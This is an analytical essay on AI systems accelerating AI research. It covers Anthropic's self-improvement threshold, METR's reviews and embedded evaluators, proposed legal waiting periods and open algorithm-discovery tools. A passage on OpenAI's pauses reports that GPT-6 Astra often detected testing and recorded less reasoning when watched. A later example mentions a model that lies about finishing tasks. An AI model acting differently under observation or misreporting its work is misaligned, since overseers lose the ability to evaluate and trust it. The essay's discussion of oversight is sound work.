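Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research is a doubling of its earlier pace. Ajeya Cotra thinks the company has already reached it. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal by that point and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

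In its August risk report, Anthropic said its models had not reached the threshold, and it invited METR to examine that claim. It rated the risk from automated research as low. A blog post about the report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), finds "noticeably less conviction" in that rating than before and notes that models had begun to max out Anthropic's best task-based tests. A maxed-out test cannot distinguish a model slightly above the highest level it can measure from one far above it.

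In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

The two findings are compatible because the threshold measures how fast research is going, while the risk depends on what the resulting models can do and how well Anthropic controls them. An early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low. If Anthropic waited until the risk was high to admit that it had crossed the threshold, the plans for better security would come too late.

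METR's doubts arose largely from evidence the public had not seen. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above two plausible. METR then calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

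An estimate of 1.97 can't establish that the true figure is below two. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.2, there is about a 44% chance that the true figure is above two. Anthropic's belief that its estimate was probably too high would reduce that chance, but hardly enough to justify an unqualified "not yet". According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but readers could not have learned from it how close the estimate was to two.

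METR also published its verdict late, 16 weeks after 15 July. By then, going by the dates in The Indian Express, Anthropic had finished training two newer internal models, so even an accurate review would have described models that Anthropic had already surpassed. If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace, as METR estimates, it made as much progress in those 16 weeks as it would previously have made in more than seven months.

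### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

An evaluator who works inside the company doesn't have to wait for the next report. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting such evaluators as the first step in his plan to slow AI progress. OpenAI promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

Anthropic announced the first arrangement on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company computers, office space, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The METR employees may not access customer data, legally privileged information, or the models' architecture.

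Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other AI companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. The METR team also works separately from other METR researchers, so even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

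METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can redact some of it.

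METR's three recent pieces of work at Anthropic were subject to quite different terms:

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the August report's section on misalignment, 20 October | The internal version of the risk report | Could block the review or redact any part |
| Assessment of the speed-up and review of the section on automated research, 5 November | The private risk report, internal data and interviews | Could redact anything not already public |
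| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Most internal tools and conversations with staff | Can't block publication, but can redact information in narrow categories fixed in advance |

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, report that Anthropic redacted nothing from their review and that they changed none of their conclusions. But they relied only on what Anthropic had written in its own report, so they were less likely to have come across anything it wanted to hide. Anthropic did redact most of the evidence behind METR's speed-up estimate, which drew on far more sensitive data.

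### Who decides what the public can read?

The new terms would be a real improvement if the redaction categories are as narrow as Anthropic suggests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. That would make it embarrassing for Anthropic to hide something merely because it looked bad.

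But Anthropic also considers information about its compute and training commercially sensitive. Outsiders need this information to judge how much AI contributes and how long an acceleration can last. Even a rule that covered only trade secrets could therefore remove most of the evidence about the loop. Reuters cites a person familiar with past negotiations as saying that information companies regard as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks.

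Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff and timely publication of assessments. It also wanted to disclose any limits on access and any redactions. Private interviews matter because an employee may be reluctant to contradict the company's account in front of a manager.

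Companies can also reduce the need for a public audit by publishing more themselves. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) judged that OpenAI's November figures on its own research contained richer data than METR's redacted report on Anthropic. However, OpenAI chose those figures, and no outsider spent 11 weeks checking them. Readers can examine OpenAI's evidence but have to trust how the company selected it, whereas they have to rely on METR's judgement about Anthropic evidence they can't see.

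That trust depends on METR's independence. Anthropic requires its evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. METR takes no money from AI companies, and none of its employees held shares in Anthropic when it did the assessment. This is better than the usual arrangement for company accounts, where the company pays its auditor.

Job offers and social ties could also influence evaluators. During the November assessment, one of its co-authors received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. METR disclosed this, and its updated policy would now require anyone in that position to step aside. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies. Evaluators without such ties would be hard to find, since few people understand this research well enough to audit it and many of them have worked together.

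Evaluators' dependence on companies for access is harder to fix. Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, so an evaluator may worry that being too critical will lose it the next invitation. METR found Anthropic's February argument inadequate in May and still got more access in October, which is some evidence against this worry in METR's case. We can't tell from the record how another company would respond to a worse finding.

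Anthropic compares the METR staff embedded at the company to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. METR's staff are there by invitation, whereas bank examiners work for the state, so a bank can't remove them or pick friendlier ones.

Even the deepest access so far had gaps. Brinsa notes that during the November assessment, METR neither asked for nor received permission to try the unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests for data. But Brinsa also notes that METR did obtain one simple and very useful fact, the date on which each internal model became available to most employees. If companies published those dates, outsiders could see how long each model had been helping with research before its release, and publishing them would reveal little about how the models work.

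### What the law and the White House accord cover

The law barely covers this period before release. Chan, Winter and colleagues conclude that existing mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify which indicators to report. They cite California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

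Either gap is enough to keep outsiders from learning how fast the loop is running. If a rule applies only at release, regulators learn nothing from it about a model that a company has used internally for six months without releasing it. A rule that covers internal use but names no indicators lets a company describe its precautions at length without disclosing how much of its research AI does. New York's act doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

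Mother Jones reports that requirements for independent audits are developing slowly through state laws, negotiations in Congress, and agreements with the White House. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the main White House agreement so far in September 2026. UA.News describes it as an agreement to conduct independent evaluations. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

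The accord extends outside scrutiny to companies that have published much less about their research than Anthropic and OpenAI. But NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026) notes that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that kept its newest model from its auditor might break a promise to the president, but it wouldn't break the law. The auditor's remit also matters, because an external auditor who checks only whether a company follows its own procedures could find that it does without learning how fast its research is going.

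Congress may be able to get information from Anthropic before any reporting law passes. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested a subpoena, and thezvi agrees that legislators should ask for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows about its acceleration. A subpoena could cover unreleased models, and Anthropic could not simply decline it as it declined some of METR's requests. It would be a poor substitute for regular reports, because legislators have to know what to ask for. In this case they do, because METR's agreement with Anthropic allowed METR to disclose that the missing evidence exists.

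## Should the law limit how fast AI may be used to build AI?

Reports and auditors can show how fast the loop is running, but they don't slow it down. So far, the companies have set most of the limits themselves. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had crossed its own threshold for AI-driven research. Less than three weeks later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a legal speed limit.

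### Anthropic's threshold

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety rules, AI reaches the threshold for automated research if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers for at most five times what they cost. AI can also reach the threshold through "dramatic acceleration", which Anthropic's share filing describes as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

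Dramatic acceleration requires that AI capabilities improve at double the old rate, or that Anthropic expects them to. The old rate is either the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI or the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that automation caused a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that progress will speed up even more if the trend continues.

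Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). If compute still only tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow 27-fold. Anthropic notes that doubling the rate of progress is not the same as doubling researchers' productivity.

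Crossing the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to do ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, and test Claude's alignment systematically. It also plans to publish risk reports that at least one outside expert reviews. It recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, under which any developer that crosses the threshold should make a strong argument that its models would not significantly help anyone cause a catastrophe, including a state-backed team with a stolen copy or the developer's own chief executive. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following these recommendations on its own.

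Anthropic does promise to delay development, but only if it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The best public models are only weeks apart, so Anthropic could hardly claim to have that evidence now.

### From "may imminently meet" to "have met"

Anthropic revised its account of the threshold twice in about two weeks, while preparing to sell shares to the public. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the three versions. In the first, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it admitted that it had missed one in this way before, and it also said in the amended filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

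In the second amendment, on 10 November, Anthropic said it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. It also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 a day earlier, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). In the system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the card covers one model, while the test for dramatic acceleration covers the pace across models and lets Anthropic count progress that it expects but hasn't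 yet made.

Counting expected progress makes sense for a warning, because a benchmark score is available only after the research behind the model is finished. A company that waits for the scores will always be late. But forecasts are harder for outsiders to check than scores. Anthropic didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Its redactions also kept METR from publishing some material, including forecasts for future models.

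Zinner found no announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. People who follow the company's safety publications could easily have missed it, while investors were told in the filing that gave the price range for the shares. At least part of this has an innocent explanation, since a company can be sued for leaving a known risk out of such a filing but faces no similar penalty for not announcing it in its newsroom.

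### Why the companies won't promise to stop

Anthropic has loosened its rules. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could not deploy a model that needed stronger safeguards until they were in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

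In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a member of Anthropic's staff, writing in a personal capacity, defends the change to the policy. Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had warned in it that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The staff member concedes that people could easily have thought the promises were binding. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi says many people did rely on them when making important decisions. Anthropic didn't break its own rules, but the episode is a good reason not to treat any company's threshold as a fixed limit.

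OpenAI's highest threshold is harder to reach than Anthropic's, which requires only a doubling of the pace of progress. In the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, AI reaches the "critical" level of self-improvement if it works as a superhuman research scientist, or if a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and this continues for several months. Google's 2025 framework refers to progress "substantially accelerating" from historical rates but gives no number, so Google has to judge for itself what counts as substantial.

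Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that since 2025 OpenAI's framework has also allowed the company to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. She attributes this to competition, since no company wants to slow down first, even if they all agree that slowing down would be safer.

### Amodei's waiting period

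Amodei published his proposal on 30 November in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When a company trains a frontier model much more capable than earlier ones, the law would bar the company from using that model to improve the next ones for an initial 60 to 90 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera y Anthropic retrasa*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. The wait would give people time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor under control.

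The wait is one of five principles that Amodei wants Congress to adopt for frontier companies, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, when they start using it internally, and before they release it. They would also have to accept outside tests, audits and embedded evaluators. Regulators could block the training or deployment of a model that passes a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on compute but proposes no specific levels.

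Amodei says today's models can't yet improve themselves autonomously but might be able to in the near future. But the wait would also restrict assisted self-improvement. A researcher who only wanted the new model to help debug its successor's training code would have to use an older model until the wait ended.

Anthropic has begun trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, while smaller research projects continue. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* reports that the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said no incident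 had prompted the delay and he would extend it if safety and security had not improved enough by January.

These steps go further than Anthropic's filing suggested. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi read the October version as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed at "closing the loop". A six-week delay is a real disadvantage when, as Amodei says, American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Amodei describes the measures as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

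### What a 60-day wait would change

Suppose a company takes 90 days to get from one finished model to the next, with its newest model helping throughout. If all work on the successor stopped during a 60-day wait, the cycle would take 150 days, and the company would move at 60% of its old pace. A company with a 30-day cycle would go from 30 days to 90, a third of its old pace.

In practice, people would keep working with older models. Suppose they work half as fast without the newest one, so they do 30 days' worth of work in 60 days. The company with the 90-day cycle then has 60 days of work left, so its cycle takes 120 days. The company with the 30-day cycle finishes the successor on day 60, just as the newest model becomes available, so that model contributes nothing to its immediate successor.

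| Cycle without a wait | 14-day wait, work continues at half speed | 60-day wait, work continues at half speed | 60-day wait, work stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 97 days | 120 days | 150 days |
| 30 days | 37 days | 60 days | 90 days |

A fixed wait therefore slows a fast loop much more than a slow one. This is useful if nobody knows whether the loop will speed up or fade. If it fades, the wait delays each model by a few weeks. If cycles keep getting shorter, the wait takes up a growing share of each one and slows the feedback of gains into the next round. Anthropic's 14-day wait would lengthen a 90-day cycle by only 8%, or 16% if all work stopped, so for now the wait's main benefit is giving people time to examine the model.

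The wait limits how often a new model can start to help, but not how much better each model is. A company could respond by training fewer, larger models. It could also make many updates, each too small to trigger a wait. To prevent this, a regulator could compare each new model with the last one that had completed a wait, rather than with its immediate predecessor. If each update raises a measure of capability by 4%, and the limit is 15%, no update triggers a wait when compared with the one before it, but the fourth does when compared with the starting model, because 1.04⁴ is about 1.17.

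### Other ways to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which is more cautious than Amodei's proposal. According to the letter, society "may need the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing automated AI development, but they did not ask for a slowdown now. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the letter.

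In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, an analysis from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist and Khan identify three claims in the letter: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that having the option to slow down is a good response. They consider all three uncertain. They also warn that slowing down could delay benefits from AI such as new medicines and cheap robotic labour. They recommend that the government take steps now that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated. This seems sensible, but the option to slow down will help only if somebody is willing to use it in time.

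A second possibility is to require human approval for key research decisions, such as starting a large training run or letting a model change its own training code. The National Law Review article recommended something similar. An approval rule targets autonomous self-improvement more directly than a waiting period does, because a person has to take part. But it slows the loop only if that person takes the time to understand each decision. A 60-day wait guarantees the time, but doesn't ensure that anyone uses it to examine the model. The two rules would work better together, with approval at the end of the wait depending on what people had found out.

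The companies could also keep relying on temporary pauses. OpenAI stopped its largest training run for a few weeks in the summer of 2026, after finding that GPT-6 Astra was extremely good at hacking. Rodriguez calls the decision admirable but notes that OpenAI then released Astra even though its testers said they couldn't tell whether it was safe. About half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. One company's pause also doesn't stop the others. Google introduced four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last of them less than two weeks before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay.

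Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to permanently outlaw "superintelligent" AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's*. The Times of Israel's *A machine without a Sabbath* reports that Casar has also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. That ban would forbid a way of building AI, whereas the bill would forbid a kind of AI no matter how a company builds it.

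A ban on autonomous self-improvement might find support well beyond Casar's allies. Amodei calls the practice "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company", and Dean Ball, who opposes restrictions on assisted self-improvement, wants laws that keep people in practical control of AI development. But the human share of the work will probably shrink gradually, so lawmakers would have to set a minimum. The ban would also not affect the doubling that METR estimated at Anthropic, which came mostly from AI assisting people.

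The most drastic proposal would use hardware to enforce a pause in training frontier models. In October, more than two dozen researchers suggested that chipmakers stop producing chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, suggested a pause of about ten years. Companies could still use algorithm-discovery systems to schedule data-centre jobs or look for mathematical constructions, but they could not use the results to train new frontier models. This would stop the self-improvement loop, but it would also stop a great deal of unrelated research.

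### Would a limit block useful work?

Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional the week after METR's assessment came out, before Amodei's November essay. He objects to policies that treat any use of AI to improve AI as a danger, and compares them to the shift in parts of the climate movement from opposing carbon emissions to opposing energy use in general. He accepts that assisted self-improvement could make AI more dangerous in areas such as cryptography and chemistry. But a model that is better at designing chemicals might also find new materials, and one that finds holes in software is finding holes that attackers could already have used.

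He also argues that safety depends on AI. Every frontier company plans to use increasingly capable models to monitor its agents, strengthen its security and do alignment research. He thinks making AI safe would become much harder, and perhaps impossible, if the law prevented this.

A waiting period avoids much of this. It delays use of the newest model by two or three months instead of forbidding it, exempts safety work, and would not stop a biologist from using the model to look for a drug. But Ball also points out that research in fields like interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, can improve a model's capabilities as well as its safety. This makes the exemption hard to apply. If a team uses the new model to find out why its predecessor lies about finishing tasks, the fix makes the next model more honest and probably better at finishing tasks too. Exempting this project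 would let companies present much of their research as safety work, but not exempting it would delay work the exemption was meant to protect.

Ball would rather have embedded evaluators, disclosure of worrying incidents, strong cybersecurity and audits. Ball and Amodei therefore differ mainly on whether companies should also have to slow down while outsiders monitor them. Ball's measures may be enough if evaluators can keep up with AI-driven AI development. METR's August review came out 16 weeks after the date it covered, which suggests that evaluators can't always keep up.

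### Who would enforce it, and on whom?

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, thinks Amodei's plan relies too much on the regulator. According to Freedom Bunker, he complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses how to align the officials who could switch it off. Le Pogam also expects the large companies, which have many lawyers, to write the rules and shut everyone else out.

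The second complaint is weaker against the waiting period than against the rest of the plan. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, and delaying the newest and most capable models gives companies with less capable ones a chance to catch up. But Anthropic already pays many of the costs of audits and embedded evaluators voluntarily, so requiring them would add less to its expenses than to those of a company that had just reached the frontier.

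The first complaint is harder to answer. An official who can block a training run could use that power to favour one company or to extract concessions. Amodei wants regulators to follow a defined procedure, but that would only partly prevent such abuse. A fixed wait gives regulators less discretion than a power to block, because it ends automatically unless the agency extends it. A law could therefore limit the risk by requiring the agency to publish its reasons for an extension, or by letting the company appeal.

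Zvi Mowshowitz has nearly the opposite worry. He supports mandatory risk reports, tests and audits, but doubts they would have enough "teeth". He can't see how to write requirements for a risk report that companies such as xAI or Meta couldn't easily game. Anthropic has one safety document for California's SB 53 and another, its scaling policy, that he regards as the real one. A careless company could submit an inadequate report with all the required headings, so the law would need to specify who could reject it and what would happen then.

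Amodei proposes that authorities could stop a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable. This would be a serious sanction, but its strength would depend on the regulator's willingness to use it against a company worth a trillion dollars. A waiting period is easier to enforce in one respect, because an inspector can use a log to compare the date the model finished training with the date it first worked on its successor. A company would look for a loophole in the definition of "worked on its successor".

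According to thezvi's summary in *Being Against Handoverism*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak thinks people can keep control of AI only with some cap on the rate of progress, but he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. A waiting period is a partial answer at best, since it limits when each step can happen but not how large it can be.

### What if China doesn't wait?

American rules would not bind companies in China, so the United States could lose its lead if it slowed down. Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he thinks the American lead is large enough to allow a slowdown, as long as the United States also restricts chip exports and China's remote access to data centres.

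The cycle example shows roughly how much of the American lead a wait would use up. If the wait lengthened American cycles from 90 days to 120, American companies would make as much progress in a year as they used to make in nine months. A Chinese company that kept to the old pace would gain three months a year, so it would close a seven-month gap, the average that Epoch AI found, in a little over two years. If all work stopped during the wait, the gap would close in about a year and a half. If both sides had reached 30-day cycles and the wait lengthened only the American ones to 60 days, the gap would close in 14 months.

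These figures probably overstate how quickly China would catch up, because following is easier than leading. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes when measured by how soon China could push the frontier forward on its own. Even so, the faster the loop, the more ground America would lose by waiting alone, and the wait is meant for a fast loop. A 60-day wait could work as a temporary measure for America alone, but a permanent one would need China's agreement.

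Any agreement would also need a way to check that both sides were complying. Scientific American notes that the huge computing infrastructure behind frontier AI makes a slowdown harder to monitor and enforce. The researchers who proposed the chip rule think that training's need for so much infrastructure would instead help governments control it through the supply of chips, which a few companies dominate. Both may be right, since counting chips is much easier than finding out whether a data centre is using them to let a three-week-old model work on its successor.

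### Washington and the states

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has been willing to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus. Donald Trump has issued an executive order on AI, but in June Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei thought it should go further and require tests for several dangers, including automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The White House's September accord with six companies is voluntary.

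The states have been more active, which has led to a dispute over preemption, that is, whether federal law should stop them from making their own rules. In 2025, Republicans tried to use Trump's tax bill to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Attorneys general from both parties objected. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei called the plan "far too blunt an instrument" because, without a federal standard, nobody would have been regulating AI.

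Newer proposals combine preemption of state laws with some federal rules. Amodei now argues that a federal law should set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that obeying the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz agrees, and would accept a single national rule for matters such as content labels, deepfakes and child safety, but not for frontier AI.

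Companies might prefer a single rule on waiting periods because a company normally develops its next frontier model once, for all its customers. If federal law required 60 days and California required 90, a developer in California would have to wait 90 days for everything, so California would in effect set the pace for the country's leading companies. Developers could respond by moving research to another state. For those who fear that Congress will act too late or too weakly, the main argument against preemption is that it would stop states from imposing a longer wait.

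According to *Страх от загуба на контрол*, Congress may be more open to a law after the Democrats take control in January 2027. Trump could still veto it. The only waiting period now in force is the 14 days Anthropic set for itself, which it can shorten or drop.

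## Would openness spread the benefits or the danger?

Amodei's rules would apply only to the few companies at the frontier. Other people can already run algorithm-discovery systems, because the code for several is free and they are cheap to run, but these people lack the strongest models and large amounts of compute. Wider access to both would spread power over AI much more than free code does, but it would also spread more of the danger.

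### Four kinds of openness

A company can publish an algorithm it has discovered, the code of the system that found it, or the weights (parameters) of its models. It can also let outsiders use its compute.

| What outsiders get | What they can check | What they can do | Can the owner take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A discovered algorithm | Whether it works | Use it, if they have suitable machines | No |
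| The discovery system's code | How the search works and where it goes wrong | Run their own searches with a model from elsewhere | No |
| Model weights | How the model behaves, without asking permission | Run or retrain the model with nobody watching | No |
| Compute | Whether results hold up in larger experiments | Train and test at a scale they couldn't afford | Yes |

Organisations with the most machines gain the most from a published algorithm. Google's data-centre scheduling rule, which Novikov and colleagues published in full, recovered 0.7% of the company's computing resources. If it worked equally well elsewhere, a company with 100,000 machines would gain the equivalent of 700, and a university with 100 would gain less than one.

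A discovery system's code shows only part of how it gets results, because much of the work goes into the evaluator and the way a person sets up the problem. A practitioner quoted in InfoQ's *Google's AlphaEvolve Reaches General Availability with Evolutionary Code Optimization as a Service* (2026) attributes most of such systems' results to this work. Publishing AlphaEvolve's code also would not reveal what Google had found with it.

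Weights and compute matter more for the self-improvement loop. Of the two, compute is the only one the owner still controls after sharing it. That is safer if a user turns out to be dangerous, but it also means the owner continues to decide who gets access.

### What is already open

OpenEvolve, the program that the German Aerospace Center's team used, follows AlphaEvolve's published design. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, is another open system (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025). It is designed to need fewer attempts. It discards near-copies of earlier programs before testing them and sends more requests to whichever language model has been producing the biggest improvements.

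Researchers often compare these systems on the problem of packing 26 circles into a square. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's score within 150 programs. Ishibashi and colleagues measured what OpenEvolve and their own system, Vesper, cost to run on the same problem:

| System | Language model | Programs tried | Cost of the model | Best sum of radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.1-codex-mini | 1,487 | $27 | 2.481 |
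| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2 | 1,671 | $107 | 2.419 |
| OpenEvolve | GPT-5.2-codex | 1,510 | $245 | 2.541 |
| Vesper | GPT-5.1-codex-mini | 101 | $42 | 2.627 |
| Vesper | GPT-5.2-codex | 338 | $391 | 2.636 |
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini | – | – | 2.636 |

Vesper matched AlphaEvolve after spending about $38. Ishibashi and colleagues ran each setting only twice and were testing OpenEvolve as a rival to their own system, so another team might get better results from it. But a bigger budget alone didn't help OpenEvolve much. With GPT-5.2 and $392, it reached only 2.502. OpenEvolve and Vesper both used closed OpenAI models in these tests, so open code did not make the researchers independent of a frontier developer.

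Scoring a circle packing takes very little compute, unlike most AI research. Lange and colleagues also tried ShinkaEvolve on a problem from AI training. Many large models contain small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. If the router keeps choosing the same experts, the others are wasted, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. ShinkaEvolve started with a standard penalty and added a term that applies only when an expert's share of the text falls below a minimum.

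Each test required training a model with 556 million parameters, so Sakana AI ran only 30 rounds. The new penalty then beat the standard one in a model about five times as large, at all three strengths tested. Sakana AI published the formula, so a frontier developer can use it for free. If it also works in much larger models, that developer will gain far more from it than Sakana AI did.

The agent that sped up Karpathy's training run is public too, under the name autoresearch. Karpathy (2026) describes how the agent changes the training code, trains a small model for five minutes, keeps the change if the result improved, and repeats this overnight on one chip. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that in an early run, the agent tried about 700 changes in two days and kept about 20. The changes it kept also worked on a model with twice as many layers, and they cut the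 time to train a model of GPT-2's ability from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Such runs are cheap. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy's cost of about $73 for three hours on eight chips, or about $3 per chip-hour. At that price, 100 five-minute trials on one chip cost $25, plus the cost of using the language model. The Darwin Gödel Machine is more expensive to run. Zhang and colleagues published its code, but its two-week run relied on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which came with "significant API costs."

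None of these systems trains a better version of the language model that does the searching. *RSI-Master* (2026) comes closer. Its agents run on the open-weight model Kimi-K3 and have 12 hours to improve either a 4-billion-parameter model on one chip or a 35-billion-parameter model on eight. Anyone can download Kimi-K3 and the models the agents work on. But to improve Kimi-K3 itself, the agents would almost certainly need far more than eight chips.

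### AlphaEvolve for rent

Google sells access to AlphaEvolve instead of publishing its code. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) lists some customers' results. FM Logistic used it to improve its warehouse routes by 10.4%, and PacBio, which makes DNA sequencers, used it to cut errors in detecting genetic variants by 30%.

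Google's AlphaEvolve service spreads some of the benefits but little of the power. Customers keep the algorithms they find, but Google keeps the models and decides who may use them. Even Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which tests AlphaEvolve's programs on one of the world's fastest supercomputers, gets the programs from Google's service.

Renting access to AlphaEvolve does little to help outsiders scrutinize it. Customers can read the winning program but can't inspect the models that wrote it. InfoQ notes that Google's announcement included no independent benchmarks or price, so outsiders can't tell whether AlphaEvolve is better value than a $38 run of another system.

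### How far behind are outsiders?

Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year on Epoch's Capabilities Index, that lag is a gap of a little under five points. If the frontier moved twice as fast and the lag stayed at four months, the gap would grow to more than nine points.

The lag is longer if we count from when a company starts using a model internally. If the company uses the model for six months before releasing it, and an open-weight model catches up four months after the release, the open-weight model arrives ten months after the company's own researchers got access to theirs.

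The gap in compute is much larger. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, not counting chips for experiments. That would pay for 63 of Vesper's $38 searches. The model Karpathy can train for $73 is about as good as GPT-2, which came out in 2019.

Using a weaker model matters more for some tasks than for others. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues compared language models with older methods for tuning a training run in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026). They gave each method 24 hours on one chip and repeated the test three times. They scored the trained model by how many bits it needed to encode each byte of new text, so lower is better. The starting score was 0.991.

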